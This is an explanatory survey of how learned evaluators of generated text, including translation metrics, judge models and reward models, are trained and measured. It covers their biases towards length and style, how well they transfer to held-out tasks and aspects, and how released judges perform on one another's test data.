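# How well learned evaluators of generated text generalise to new tasks and withstand adversarial inputs

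## What learned evaluators are and how their accuracy is measured

A learned evaluator is a model trained on examples of earlier judgments to score or compare texts written by other models. Developers use learned evaluators because human readers are slow and expensive. Evaluators rank competing systems, filter training data for new models, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers and is adjusted towards those that score well. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a use after training, in which an evaluator verifies a model's candidate answers. The effect of a biased evaluator depends on how it is used. It can rank systems wrongly or, if it supplies rewards, change what the next model writes.

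How far we can rely on these models depends on whether their accuracy on familiar material carries over to new material and to text designed to mislead them.

### Three families

Learned metrics come from machine translation. Older metrics such as BLEU counted the word sequences that a machine translation shared with a human one. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) replaced this counting with a trained model of the same name, which scores a machine translation using the source sentence and a human reference translation. In the model's main form, a pretrained multilingual language model turns each of the three texts into a vector, and a small network converts the vectors into a score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and a human rating.

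The human labels come in several kinds. In direct assessment, annotators score a translation from 0 to 100. Edit rate measures how much a translator had to change to repair the output. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark individual errors; in Rei and colleagues' version, a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times as much. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that direct assessments remain the most abundant source of training data for learned translation metrics. Most of the ratings come from the yearly WMT translation competitions, which tend to reuse the same domains, such as news. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) suspected that this made the metrics look more accurate than they were, and found that COMET lost much of its advantage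 on biomedical text.

A judge model is a language model that reads a request and one or more answers and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Some judges are general-purpose models given the criteria in a prompt. Others are trained further (fine-tuned) on examples of judging, with verdicts from human annotators or a stronger model.

Reward models turn a request and an answer into a single number, which then serves to train another model, the policy. Their training data are pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. The usual method, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set out, treats the difference between the two scores as a statement of probability:

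P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training raises this probability across the whole dataset. The formula doesn't define quality, so the evaluator can learn to rely on any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

The choices need not come from people, either. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three preference datasets. Human annotators labelled WebGPT, while the labels for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, came from upvotes. RLCD was synthetic, and its makers generated the worse answers with prompts that, for example, asked for unhelpful output. A reward model usually gives no reasons, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, and its training data determines its criteria.

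The families overlap in practice. A judge model can supply the training reward, and a reward model can rank finished systems.

### Training a judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe how judge models are usually trained. Developers collect requests, answers and verdicts, then choose a prompt format, which determines what the judge reads and what form its verdict takes. Finally, they fine-tune a language model to produce the verdict from the prompt.

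*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), which introduced one of the early open judges, shows how to train an evaluator at large scale. The researchers gathered 105,000 requests, collected answers from 11 open models, and drew a random pair of answers for each request. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored both answers in every pair and wrote out its reasons. A fixed prompt template held the request, the two answers and an optional reference answer. The judge had to give the two scores first and its reasoning after. The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chat model, in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the examples and kept 5,000 for validation. GPT-4's labels cost about $4,000.

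Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to return a pair of scores for 77% of the validation questions, whereas the fine-tuned versions returned scores for all of them. The largest JudgeLM matched GPT-4's verdict 89% of the time. GPT-4 also labelled the training data, and the validation questions and answers came from the same collection, so this figure mainly measures how well JudgeLM imitates GPT-4 on familiar kinds of data.

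### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Pointwise judging scores a single answer on a scale. Pairwise judging picks the better of two answers, sometimes allowing a tie. Pairwise judging suits collecting preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that grading against a rubric and giving educational feedback require an absolute score, because a student needs to know how good the solution is, not just whether it is better than a classmate's.

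Scores are easy to turn into comparisons, by scoring two answers separately and seeing which number is higher. Turning comparisons into scores takes more work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used an answer's average win rate against the other answers in its group as its reward. Training a policy this way took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge.

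### The measures

Researchers test evaluators by comparing their output with human judgments or with verdicts known to be correct, a practice called meta-evaluation. When an evaluator compares two answers, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the same answer as the reference verdict. Random guessing would average 50%.

Many judge models favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second, and plain accuracy can hide this bias. Singh and colleagues therefore run every pair twice, once in each order, and count it as correct only if the judge names the better answer both times. If a judge is right in both orders on 60 pairs out of 100, right in only one order on 30, and wrong in both on 10, its plain accuracy over the 200 verdicts is 75%, but its accuracy under the stricter rule is 60%.

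The stricter rule also lowers the chance score to 25%, because two independent coin tosses are both right a quarter of the time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. A score of 40% is therefore poor but still above chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored between 28% and 32% on Singh and colleagues' mathematics pairs before any training as a judge.

Self-consistency, a related but less strict measure, is how often the verdict stays the same after the two answers are swapped, whether or not it was right. Zhu and colleagues raised it from 73.5% to 78.9% in their smallest model by adding a copy of each training example with the answers swapped.

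For metrics that score many texts, the common measure is Kendall's tau, which asks how well two orderings agree. The version that Rei and colleagues used is:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

A pair is concordant when the metric orders it as the human raters did, and discordant otherwise, including when the metric gives both texts the same score. Suppose raters rank four translations A, B, C and D from best to worst, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.62. The metric orders five of the six pairs as the raters did and reverses B and C, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement.

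Under this definition, accuracy equals (1 + τ) / 2. On English-to-Czech translation, the best COMET variant reached a τ of 0.603 and BLEU reached 0.364, so they ordered about 80% and 68% of pairs correctly. The competition excluded pairs whose human ratings were within 25 points of each other, so these figures cover only the clearer cases.

Accuracy can mislead when an evaluator accepts or rejects answers one at a time. If 90 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its false positive rate, the share of wrong or worthless answers it accepts, is 100%. The false positive rate matters most when someone is trying to get a bad answer accepted.

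### Why a high score can mean little

If the longer answer is the better one in 80 of 100 training pairs, a judge that only compares lengths scores 80%, the same as a judge that weighs the content and gets one pair in five wrong. Accuracy on this dataset cannot distinguish the two judges. Testing on held-out pairs does not help, because the longer answer is the better one just as often in those pairs.

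If both judges then compare 100 new pairs in which the longer answer is better only 20 times, the judge that assesses content should keep an accuracy near 80%, provided the new pairs are no harder. The accuracy of the judge that picks the longer answer drops to 20%.

That 20% is more informative than a drop to 50% would be. A score near chance can have many causes, such as pairs that are too hard, noisy labels, or the loss of a cue that used to help. But random guessing would get 20 or fewer right out of 100 less than once in a billion attempts, so a score that low means the judge was systematically relying on something that favoured the wrong text. Reversing every verdict would bring the score back to 80%.

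In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases among the common shortcuts in reward models.

In the open preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs. This imbalance still had a large effect on reward models. A model trained on WebGPT reached 61.5% accuracy, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the team balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On the synthetic RLCD data, however, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

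Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles, which are concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the Hard split. Skywork-Reward, then among the strongest reward models, scored 46.6% on the Hard split. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

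*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) found the same pattern in a reward model trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference dataset. The model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Its Normal score was well above chance with style held equal, so it had learned something about content as well as style, but style tended to outweigh content when the two conflicted. Giving some training pairs more weight and others less raised the Hard score to 56.6% and lowered the Easy score to 73.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. Two evaluators with nearly the same average accuracy can therefore behave quite differently when style and substance conflict.

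Human labels can also favour longer text, so an evaluator's preference for length is not purely its own error. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer, and in the 300 comparisons that the team later repeated, the lawyers had preferred it 70.3% of the time. When the team regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one, the same lawyers preferred the better document only 43.7% of the time. The extra length may have added useful analysis, so the experiment does not prove that the lawyers were misled, but it does show that an evaluator could faithfully reproduce expert preferences and inherit their lean towards length.

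### How test inputs can differ from training inputs

The relation between a property such as length and the quality of a text can change between training and use. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the inputs an evaluator is trained on and those it is used on, and it takes several forms.

| What changes | In training, for example | In use, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of news articles | Answers to programming questions |
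| Aspect, the quality being judged | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
| Judging format | Choosing the better of two answers | Scoring one answer from 1 to 5 |
| Domain or language | News translated into German | Medical abstracts translated into Russian |
| Author of the answers | Older, weaker models | Newer, stronger models |
| Deliberate manipulation | Ordinary answers | Answers edited or searched for to win a high score |

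Even a minor change in prompt format can make an evaluator less accurate. A small JudgeLM trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs in its usual format, but on 73.1% when the prompt included a reference answer, which should have made the task easier. Its self-consistency fell further, from 73.5% to 67.8%. Training on a mix of prompts with and without references prevented most of the decline.

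Several of these changes often occur together. A new benchmark may bring new questions, new answering models and a new scoring scale, so if accuracy falls, the cause is unclear. Singh and colleagues partly address this by treating questions and answers as separate sources of shift and varying one while holding the other fixed. Deliberate manipulation needs different treatment, because whoever writes the text can keep trying until the evaluator errs, and average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how long that would take.

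## Experiments that hold out whole tasks and aspects

One way researchers test whether an evaluator generalises is to train it on some tasks or aspects, such as the coherence of summaries, and test it on others, such as how understandable a dialogue reply is.

A score on held-out tasks or aspects needs a comparison, most usefully with the same language model before it was trained as an evaluator. Language models can already judge text to some extent, so only the improvement over the starting model reflects the training. Comparing the evaluator with older metrics shows whether it improves on them, and comparing it with a large general-purpose model that receives only a prompt shows whether the specialised training was worthwhile.

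Many of these experiments report correlations with human ratings. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, and Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

### UniEval: one yes/no question for each aspect

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, introduced UniEval, which later teams used as a point of comparison. UniEval turns every aspect into a yes/no question. To judge the coherence of a summary, the model reads the summary, the source document and the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is:

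score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here P is the probability the model gives each word as its answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. To judge a different aspect, the user changes the question.

The team trained T5, an open language model, in two phases. The first, which they call intermediate multi-task learning, used 185,523 examples of existing problems rewritten as yes/no questions. Some asked whether one text follows from another, some asked whether a sentence opens a news article, and the rest covered grammatical acceptability and general reading comprehension.

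In the second phase, the team trained the evaluator on the aspects themselves. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so the team used human-written summaries as good examples and damaged them to make bad ones. To teach factual consistency, they altered names and numbers or replaced words with their opposites. To teach fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. To teach coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and to teach relevance, they replaced several. Each aspect had 30,000 examples, half of them good.

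On SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human ratings for these four aspects, UniEval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.474, compared with 0.385 for BARTScore, the best earlier metric of its kind. Without the intermediate phase, UniEval's average fell to 0.422. Training on all four aspects at once also lowered the correlations, particularly for coherence, where the correlation was 0.495, compared with 0.546 for a model trained on coherence alone. Adding one aspect at a time and mixing in a little of the earlier data at each step raised the coherence correlation to 0.575.

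Zhong and colleagues also removed the intermediate tasks one by one from versions of UniEval trained on a single aspect. Without the task of judging whether one text follows from another, the correlation for consistency fell from 0.472 to 0.417. Without the opening-sentence task, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.546 to 0.498. Removing the general reading questions, which have nothing to do with text quality, caused the largest average drop, from 0.479 to 0.456. They attribute this to the questions having trained the model to attend to what a question means. Evaluating a new aspect depends on that skill, but this experiment measured only aspects that were in the training data.

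### UniEval on aspects and tasks outside its training

The first transfer test used the dialogue version of UniEval, which had been trained on naturalness, coherence, groundedness and engagingness. The team asked it, "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" On the Topical-Chat benchmark, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings of understandability, compared with 0.327 for USR, the best earlier metric. The Pearson correlations were closer, at 0.380 and 0.326.

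The second test applied the summarisation version of UniEval to a new task, data-to-text generation, in which a system turns structured facts about hotels and restaurants into sentences. UniEval's average Spearman correlation was 0.282 and BARTScore's was 0.263. T5 with only the intermediate phase, and so no training on aspects, reached 0.255. The aspect training added 0.027, all of it from informativeness. The correlation for naturalness barely changed (0.329 before and 0.327 after, averaged over the two datasets). The naturalness question, "Is this a fluent utterance?", closely resembled one from the intermediate phase, "Is this a fluent and linguistically acceptable sentence?"

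A less prominent result from Zhong and colleagues is more informative about when transfer works. They trained four evaluators, each on a different aspect of summaries, and tested each on all four aspects. The table gives Spearman correlations on SummEval.

| Trained only on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
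| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

The relevance evaluator judged coherence almost as well as the coherence evaluator, probably because the team made the bad examples for both aspects in the same way, by swapping in sentences from another summary. The consistency evaluator, which had learned to spot altered facts, judged coherence poorly. The gap was wider in dialogue, where an evaluator trained only on groundedness (the use of a supplied fact) had a correlation of 0.117 with coherence ratings, compared with 0.607 for the coherence evaluator.

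So transfer depended heavily on whether the two aspects involved similar flaws. Interpretation is also complicated by the tendency of human ratings of different aspects to rise and fall together. The evaluator trained only on naturalness had a correlation of 0.528 with ratings of engagingness, not far below the 0.596 for the evaluator trained on that aspect. UniEval's 0.468 on understandability could therefore come partly from measuring the general quality of a reply. A stricter test would score the same replies using the old naturalness question and check whether the new question predicts understandability any better.

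### X-Eval and a harder test for UniEval

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *X-Eval*, tested UniEval on FED, another dialogue benchmark. UniEval's average correlation with human ratings was 0.215 over five unseen aspects of single replies and 0.030 over six unseen aspects of whole conversations. They suggest that UniEval had become too specialised in single replies.

For single replies, UniEval did well on interestingness (0.435) and specificity (0.381) but very poorly on semantic appropriateness (0.051). Interestingness was not really new to it, because one of the four aspects it trained on was engagingness. Topical-Chat's raters had judged whether replies were "interesting", and Zhong and colleagues had renamed that aspect engagingness.

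On understandability, the aspect on which UniEval originally succeeded, the correlation was only 0.082. The replies came from different systems, and the term may also have meant something different, since two aspects with the same name can differ more than two with different names. Zhong and colleagues asked whether a reply is understandable, whereas the definition in X-Eval's dataset is mostly about whether the system understands the user.

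X-Eval was designed to transfer better through more varied training. It started from Flan-T5, a small instruction-following model with 780 million parameters, and added a written definition of each aspect to the input. Training turned each human rating into up to four kinds of exercise, which were scoring a text, comparing two, ranking three and answering a yes/no question. In a second stage, the model also received judgements on other aspects of the same text as hints. For a new aspect, X-Eval first evaluates the text on the aspect with the most similar definition and then uses that result as a hint.

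| Average Spearman correlation on unseen aspects in FED | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.215 | 0.030 |
| Flan-T5 before evaluator training | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| X-Eval without the second stage | 0.342 | 0.445 |
| X-Eval | 0.398 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 0.455 | 0.573 |

Flan-T5 with no evaluator training already outperformed UniEval on both halves of the benchmark. On whole conversations, it achieved most of X-Eval's score, and training added the remaining 0.09. On one aspect, flexibility, training lowered the score from 0.424 to 0.324. GPT-4, which was far larger and had no special training for the task, still scored higher than X-Eval.

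Variety in the exercises did help. When Liu and colleagues left out one kind at a time from the first stage, X-Eval's average over four benchmarks fell from 0.436 to between 0.392 and 0.411. Removing the scoring exercises caused the largest loss, even though X-Eval answers only yes/no questions in use.

### Training on a hundred tasks

Later teams used far more data. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a family of judges named FLAMe on 102 evaluation tasks, using 5.3 million human judgments and no labels from other models. The tasks included comparing two answers, rating one answer, sorting answers into categories and writing explanations. The team started from Google's 24-billion-parameter PaLM-2 and tested it before and after this training on 12 benchmarks, 11 of which they had kept out of training.

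Scores rose on nine of the 11, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on the other. The gains varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Held-out benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, preferences between two answers | 62.9 | 86.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact, whether a document supports a claim | 54.8 | 81.1 |
| ContrSearch, continuations of a text | 46.0 | 69.9 |
| LitTrans, translations of literature | 62.5 | 67.2 |
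| Dipper, paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| CoPoet, poems | 54.2 | 53.6 |

Each task outside RewardBench had at most 256 test examples. With that many, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the small differences mean little.

Two of the largest gains came on tests that closely resembled some of the training data. Many of the 102 training tasks involved judging whether a source supports a claim, which is also the task in LLM-AggreFact. In RewardBench, the score for the mathematics and code category rose from 45.2% to 94.7%, and the training data included pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions and of correct and buggy programs. The score for the "Chat Hard" category rose only from 61.2% to 66.2%.

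On eight of the 12 benchmarks, at least one of the three FLAMe versions outscored every general-purpose judge in the comparison, including GPT-4. The main version alone did so on five, one of which was not held out. Scores on held-out tasks also changed with little further training. The second version had only 50 more training steps, on data meant to improve RewardBench. Its RewardBench score rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, but its score on text continuations fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. Vu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that RewardBench results were only weakly related to results on the other held-out tasks, so success on one new task is poor evidence of success on another.

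Still, FLAMe improved on a broad range of tasks, which is evidence against a strong form of the claim that fine-tuning turns a judge into a narrow classifier. Two other open judges from 2024, Prometheus 2 and Themis, learned from labels produced by stronger models. Prometheus 2 scored 75.3% on RewardBench, well below FLAMe. In tests published with the later judge UFEval, Themis picked the more factually consistent summary 86.0% of the time but the better chat answer on MT-Bench only 37.7% of the time, with ties excluded from both figures. Themis rates each text separately, so it can give both answers the same rating and pick no winner, which may explain part of the second result.

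More recently, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FARE, a pair of judges trained on 2.5 million examples. In each round, the model wrote four judgments for an example, and the team trained it on one that reached the known verdict. The examples cover five formats: comparing two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking it without one, and rating it on a scale. Because all five were in the training data, most of the tests measure transfer to new datasets rather than new tasks.

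FARE's larger model started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and its gains were again larger on tests that resembled its training data. It improved by 15.3 percentage points on When2Call, which tests judgments about when to use a tool, and its training set included preference pairs from the same source. It improved by 10.5 points on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find faulty steps in mathematics, after training on large amounts of similar material. On RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator puts substance above style, it improved by 0.6 points.

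The closest task to a held-out one was judging the quality of software test cases, which is not among the listed training tasks. FARE scored 11.67 points higher than its starting model on this task, so broad training helped on a task it had not covered. Training on a small set of 15,000 further examples about code added another 10.48 points. The task remained hard. Even gpt-oss-120B, a model six times the size, was right in both orders on only 32% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

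Xu and colleagues also found that judges became less sensitive to answer order during training. The smaller FARE model gave the same verdict in both orders 82.3% of the time, up from 72.6% before the main training. Such an improvement can carry over to any pairwise task, whatever aspect is being judged.

### FRABench and UFEval

In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) measure transfer to unseen tasks and transfer to unseen aspects separately. They collected 112 aspects from the literature and arranged them in a tree with overall quality at the root. One branch holds universal aspects, such as fluency, that apply to many kinds of output, and the other holds task-specific aspects, such as engagingness for stories. Their dataset, FRABench, has 60,400 pairs of answers and 325,000 verdicts on single aspects, covering 28 kinds of task, some in text and some involving images. GPT-4o supplied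 nearly all the verdicts, and humans supplied those for three aspects of image generation.

The team trained UFEval, a judge with 7 billion parameters, on 18 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing. They measured transfer to new tasks by having UFEval judge the held-out tasks on universal aspects it had been trained on, such as the fluency of a translation. They measured transfer to new aspects by having it judge qualities specific to the held-out tasks. Human annotators also labelled part of the test set.

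Hong and colleagues report average accuracies on unseen tasks of 85% against GPT-4o's labels and 83% against human labels. On unseen aspects, the averages are 86.2% and 83.2%. The unweighted means of their listed results for text, image understanding, image generation and mixed output are lower, at about 81% and 78% for unseen tasks and 80% and 79% for unseen aspects. The team may have given more weight to larger groups. For image understanding and mixed output, each model's accuracy against human labels is identical in the two tests, so those results don't distinguish performance on new tasks from performance on new aspects.

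On unseen text tasks, UFEval agreed with the human labels 79.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% for its starting model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On unseen aspects, the figures were 78.3% and 49.1%. The improvement is large, but the starting model could barely do the task. When the order of the two answers was swapped in held-out text tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same verdict only 24.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for UFEval. Much of what UFEval learned may therefore have been how to compare two answers consistently, which is useful on any aspect.

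Training on a mixture of tasks also seemed to help. On a benchmark of human preferences about image understanding, accuracy without ties was 60.1% after training on image understanding alone and 67.9% after adding image-generation tasks. The model trained on both also had more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing tasks.

### How new is an unseen aspect?

Hong and colleagues expected transfer to work because aspects are interconnected, and they give engagement, naturalness and creativity as closely linked examples. These links also weaken the test, because the more closely a held-out aspect resembles a training aspect, the weaker a good score is as evidence of performance on truly new aspects.

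Their check on this used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. They drew random pairs, each with one aspect from training and one from the held-out set, and found little overlap. But random pairs are mostly unrelated. If every held-out aspect had one near twin among the 57 aspects in the training set, a random draw would find the twin about once in 57 tries, and the typical overlap would still be low. Shared wording also misses synonyms. The lists of aspects contain several pairs with similar or identical names:

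| Held-out aspect and task | Aspect in training and task |
|---|---|
| Engagement, in writing questions | Engagingness, in creative writing |
| Originality, in illustrated stories | Creativity, in creative writing |
| Correctness, in academic questions about images | Accuracy, in reading charts |
| Coverage, in writing titles | Coverage, in summarisation |
| Relevance, in extracting keywords | Relevance, in functional writing |

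Aspects with the same name may be defined differently in different tasks. The separation between training and test tasks is also loose. Text-to-image generation appears in both, with different datasets, and 10 of the 14 task-specific aspects tested for it also appear in training. Conversely, tense consistency and cultural bias are among the universal aspects counted as already seen, though neither is listed for any training task.

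Other teams defined new tasks and aspects differently. X-Eval's dataset counts an aspect as new if it belongs to a different task, so the naturalness of data-to-text output is unseen even though the naturalness of dialogue is in the training data. Three of its 13 unseen aspects share a name with another aspect in the dataset. Vu and colleagues treat the same question about a different dataset as a different task. One of FLAMe's held-out benchmarks consists of individual ratings from a summarisation dataset whose pairwise comparisons were in the training data. The score on that benchmark rose from 13.3% to 48.0%, which suggests transfer from pairwise comparisons to individual ratings on familiar material.

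There are better ways to measure how far a held-out aspect is from the training aspects. X-Eval compares the meaning of aspect definitions using a model that turns sentences into vectors, and the same method could find the nearest training aspect for each held-out one. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for near and distant aspects. Human ratings can also show how closely aspects are related. When Liu and colleagues replaced X-Eval's own verdicts on a neighbouring aspect with human ones, its average correlation on Topical-Chat rose from 0.605 to 0.664, so the ratings of one aspect carried information about another. The most direct measure is to train an evaluator on a single aspect and test it on all the others, as in UniEval's table. By that measure, aspects whose definitions look distinct can be almost interchangeable, as relevance and coherence were, or nearly unrelated.

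### Labels from the model that the judge imitates

The source of the labels can matter as much as the choice of aspects. Like JudgeLM, UFEval learned mostly from the model that also labelled its main test, which for UFEval was GPT-4o. If UFEval copies a GPT-4o preference that humans don't share, such as one for a certain style, its measured accuracy on that test will rise. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which had no such training, would lose marks for judging differently.

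The results for text fit this explanation:

| Agreement on held-out text tasks (%) | UFEval | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar aspects, GPT-4o's labels | 81.7 | 74.6 |
| Familiar aspects, human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Unseen aspects, GPT-4o's labels | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| Unseen aspects, human labels | 78.3 | 82.6 |

On familiar aspects, UFEval led by 7.1 points when scored against GPT-4o's labels but trailed by 4.0 points when scored against human labels. The human labels cover only part of the test set, so the choice of examples could explain some of the change, although both judges evaluated the same examples in each row. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on familiar aspects 84.0% of the time, five points more than UFEval, which learned from it.

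UFEval had no lead on unseen aspects, even by GPT-4o's labels. Perhaps the tendencies it learned were partly specific to particular aspects and transferred less well than its general ability to compare answers. The 7-billion-parameter model still came within about four points of Claude 3.5 on text aspects outside its training, a respectable result but a much more modest one than the comparison on GPT-4o's labels would suggest.

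## Testing released judges on one another's data

Researchers can run each finished judge on tests made for the others, instead of holding tasks out of training. Huang and colleagues did this with four open judges in a study posted in 2024 and published in 2025. The judges' makers had reported accuracy close to that of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but on tests built in much the same way as the training data.

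The four judges have 7 or 13 billion parameters and differ mainly in the format they learned. JudgeLM scores two answers side by side, and PandaLM picks the better of two. Prometheus scores a single answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Auto-J learned both to compare two answers and to score a single one. The team changed each judge's usual prompt only as much as a new test required.

### From one format to another

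The first three columns below show the percentage of pairwise verdicts that match the reference. The last shows the Pearson correlation between pointwise scores and the reference scores. The reference labels came from GPT-4 for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests and from humans for the other two.

| Evaluator | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
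| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring both answers at once | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring one answer at a time | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

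Huang and colleagues conclude that performance drops by a large margin when a judge has to use a format it was not trained on. The table supports this, but judges used in their own format often did reasonably well on another team's data. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, Auto-J beat it, and both outscored GPT-3.5.

The losses were much larger when the format changed. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and when they had to score single answers, their correlations with the reference scores were about 0.4. Auto-J, which was also trained to score single answers, reached 0.614.

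Prometheus was trained to write feedback followed by one whole-number score. Huang and colleagues instead gave it two answers in one prompt and asked for feedback followed by two scores. Its verdicts matched the reference on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, below the roughly one third expected from guessing at random among the three possible verdicts (a win for either answer, or a tie). When the team had Prometheus score each answer separately and then compared the two scores, agreement rose to 54.2%.

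Both runs used the same model, so nearly 30 points of the shortfall came from the way the team asked the question. The change moved Prometheus from last place on Auto-J's test to above JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. On JudgeLM's test, it still scored 18 points below GPT-3.5. The coarse scale may explain part of that gap, because a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two answers the same score.

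The team also tested the judges on MT-Bench, which contains conversations of several turns. All four had trained on single exchanges, and they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Prometheus, which rated one conversation at a time, did about as well as the others at 53.2%. Its prompt mentioned a reference answer but had no place for one, so this result may understate its ability. The team did not test GPT-3.5 or the judges' starting models on MT-Bench, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the extra turns and how much from GPT-4 being a far stronger model.

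### Pairs made to mislead

Format cannot explain the results on LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built in 2023 to test whether evaluators can tell which answer follows the instruction. One of its five sets, Natural, contains ordinary pairs of answers. In the other four, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example by being longer or more fluent. The Neighbor set pairs a correct answer with a polished answer to a similar instruction.

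| Accuracy on LLMBar (%) | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

On the Neighbor, GPTInst and Manual sets, every fine-tuned judge scored below a third, which is worse than guessing, even with ties allowed. Scores this low mean the judges relied on something that favoured the wrong answer. Prometheus again had to score two answers at once, so its results reflect both trouble with the format and poor judgment. The other three used the pairwise prompts they were trained with and did no better.

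GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 93.5% on the ordinary pairs to 64.2% on Neighbor, but it stayed above chance on every set.

### Prompts that changed little

An evaluator that follows its instructions should behave differently when a user asks about safety instead of overall quality. Huang and colleagues tested this on datasets for factual accuracy (HaluEval), toxicity (ToxicChat) and safety (SALAD-Bench). They ran Auto-J and Prometheus with a prompt that named the aspect being judged, and again with each judge's general prompt.

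On HaluEval's questions and answers, Auto-J scored 58.3% with the factuality prompt and 59.6% with the general one. Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9%, even though it was designed to follow detailed rubrics. Both judges did worse with the specific prompt than with the general one on all three parts of HaluEval and on ToxicChat, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on the HaluEval questions, but GPT-3.5 scored 57.5%, no better than Auto-J.

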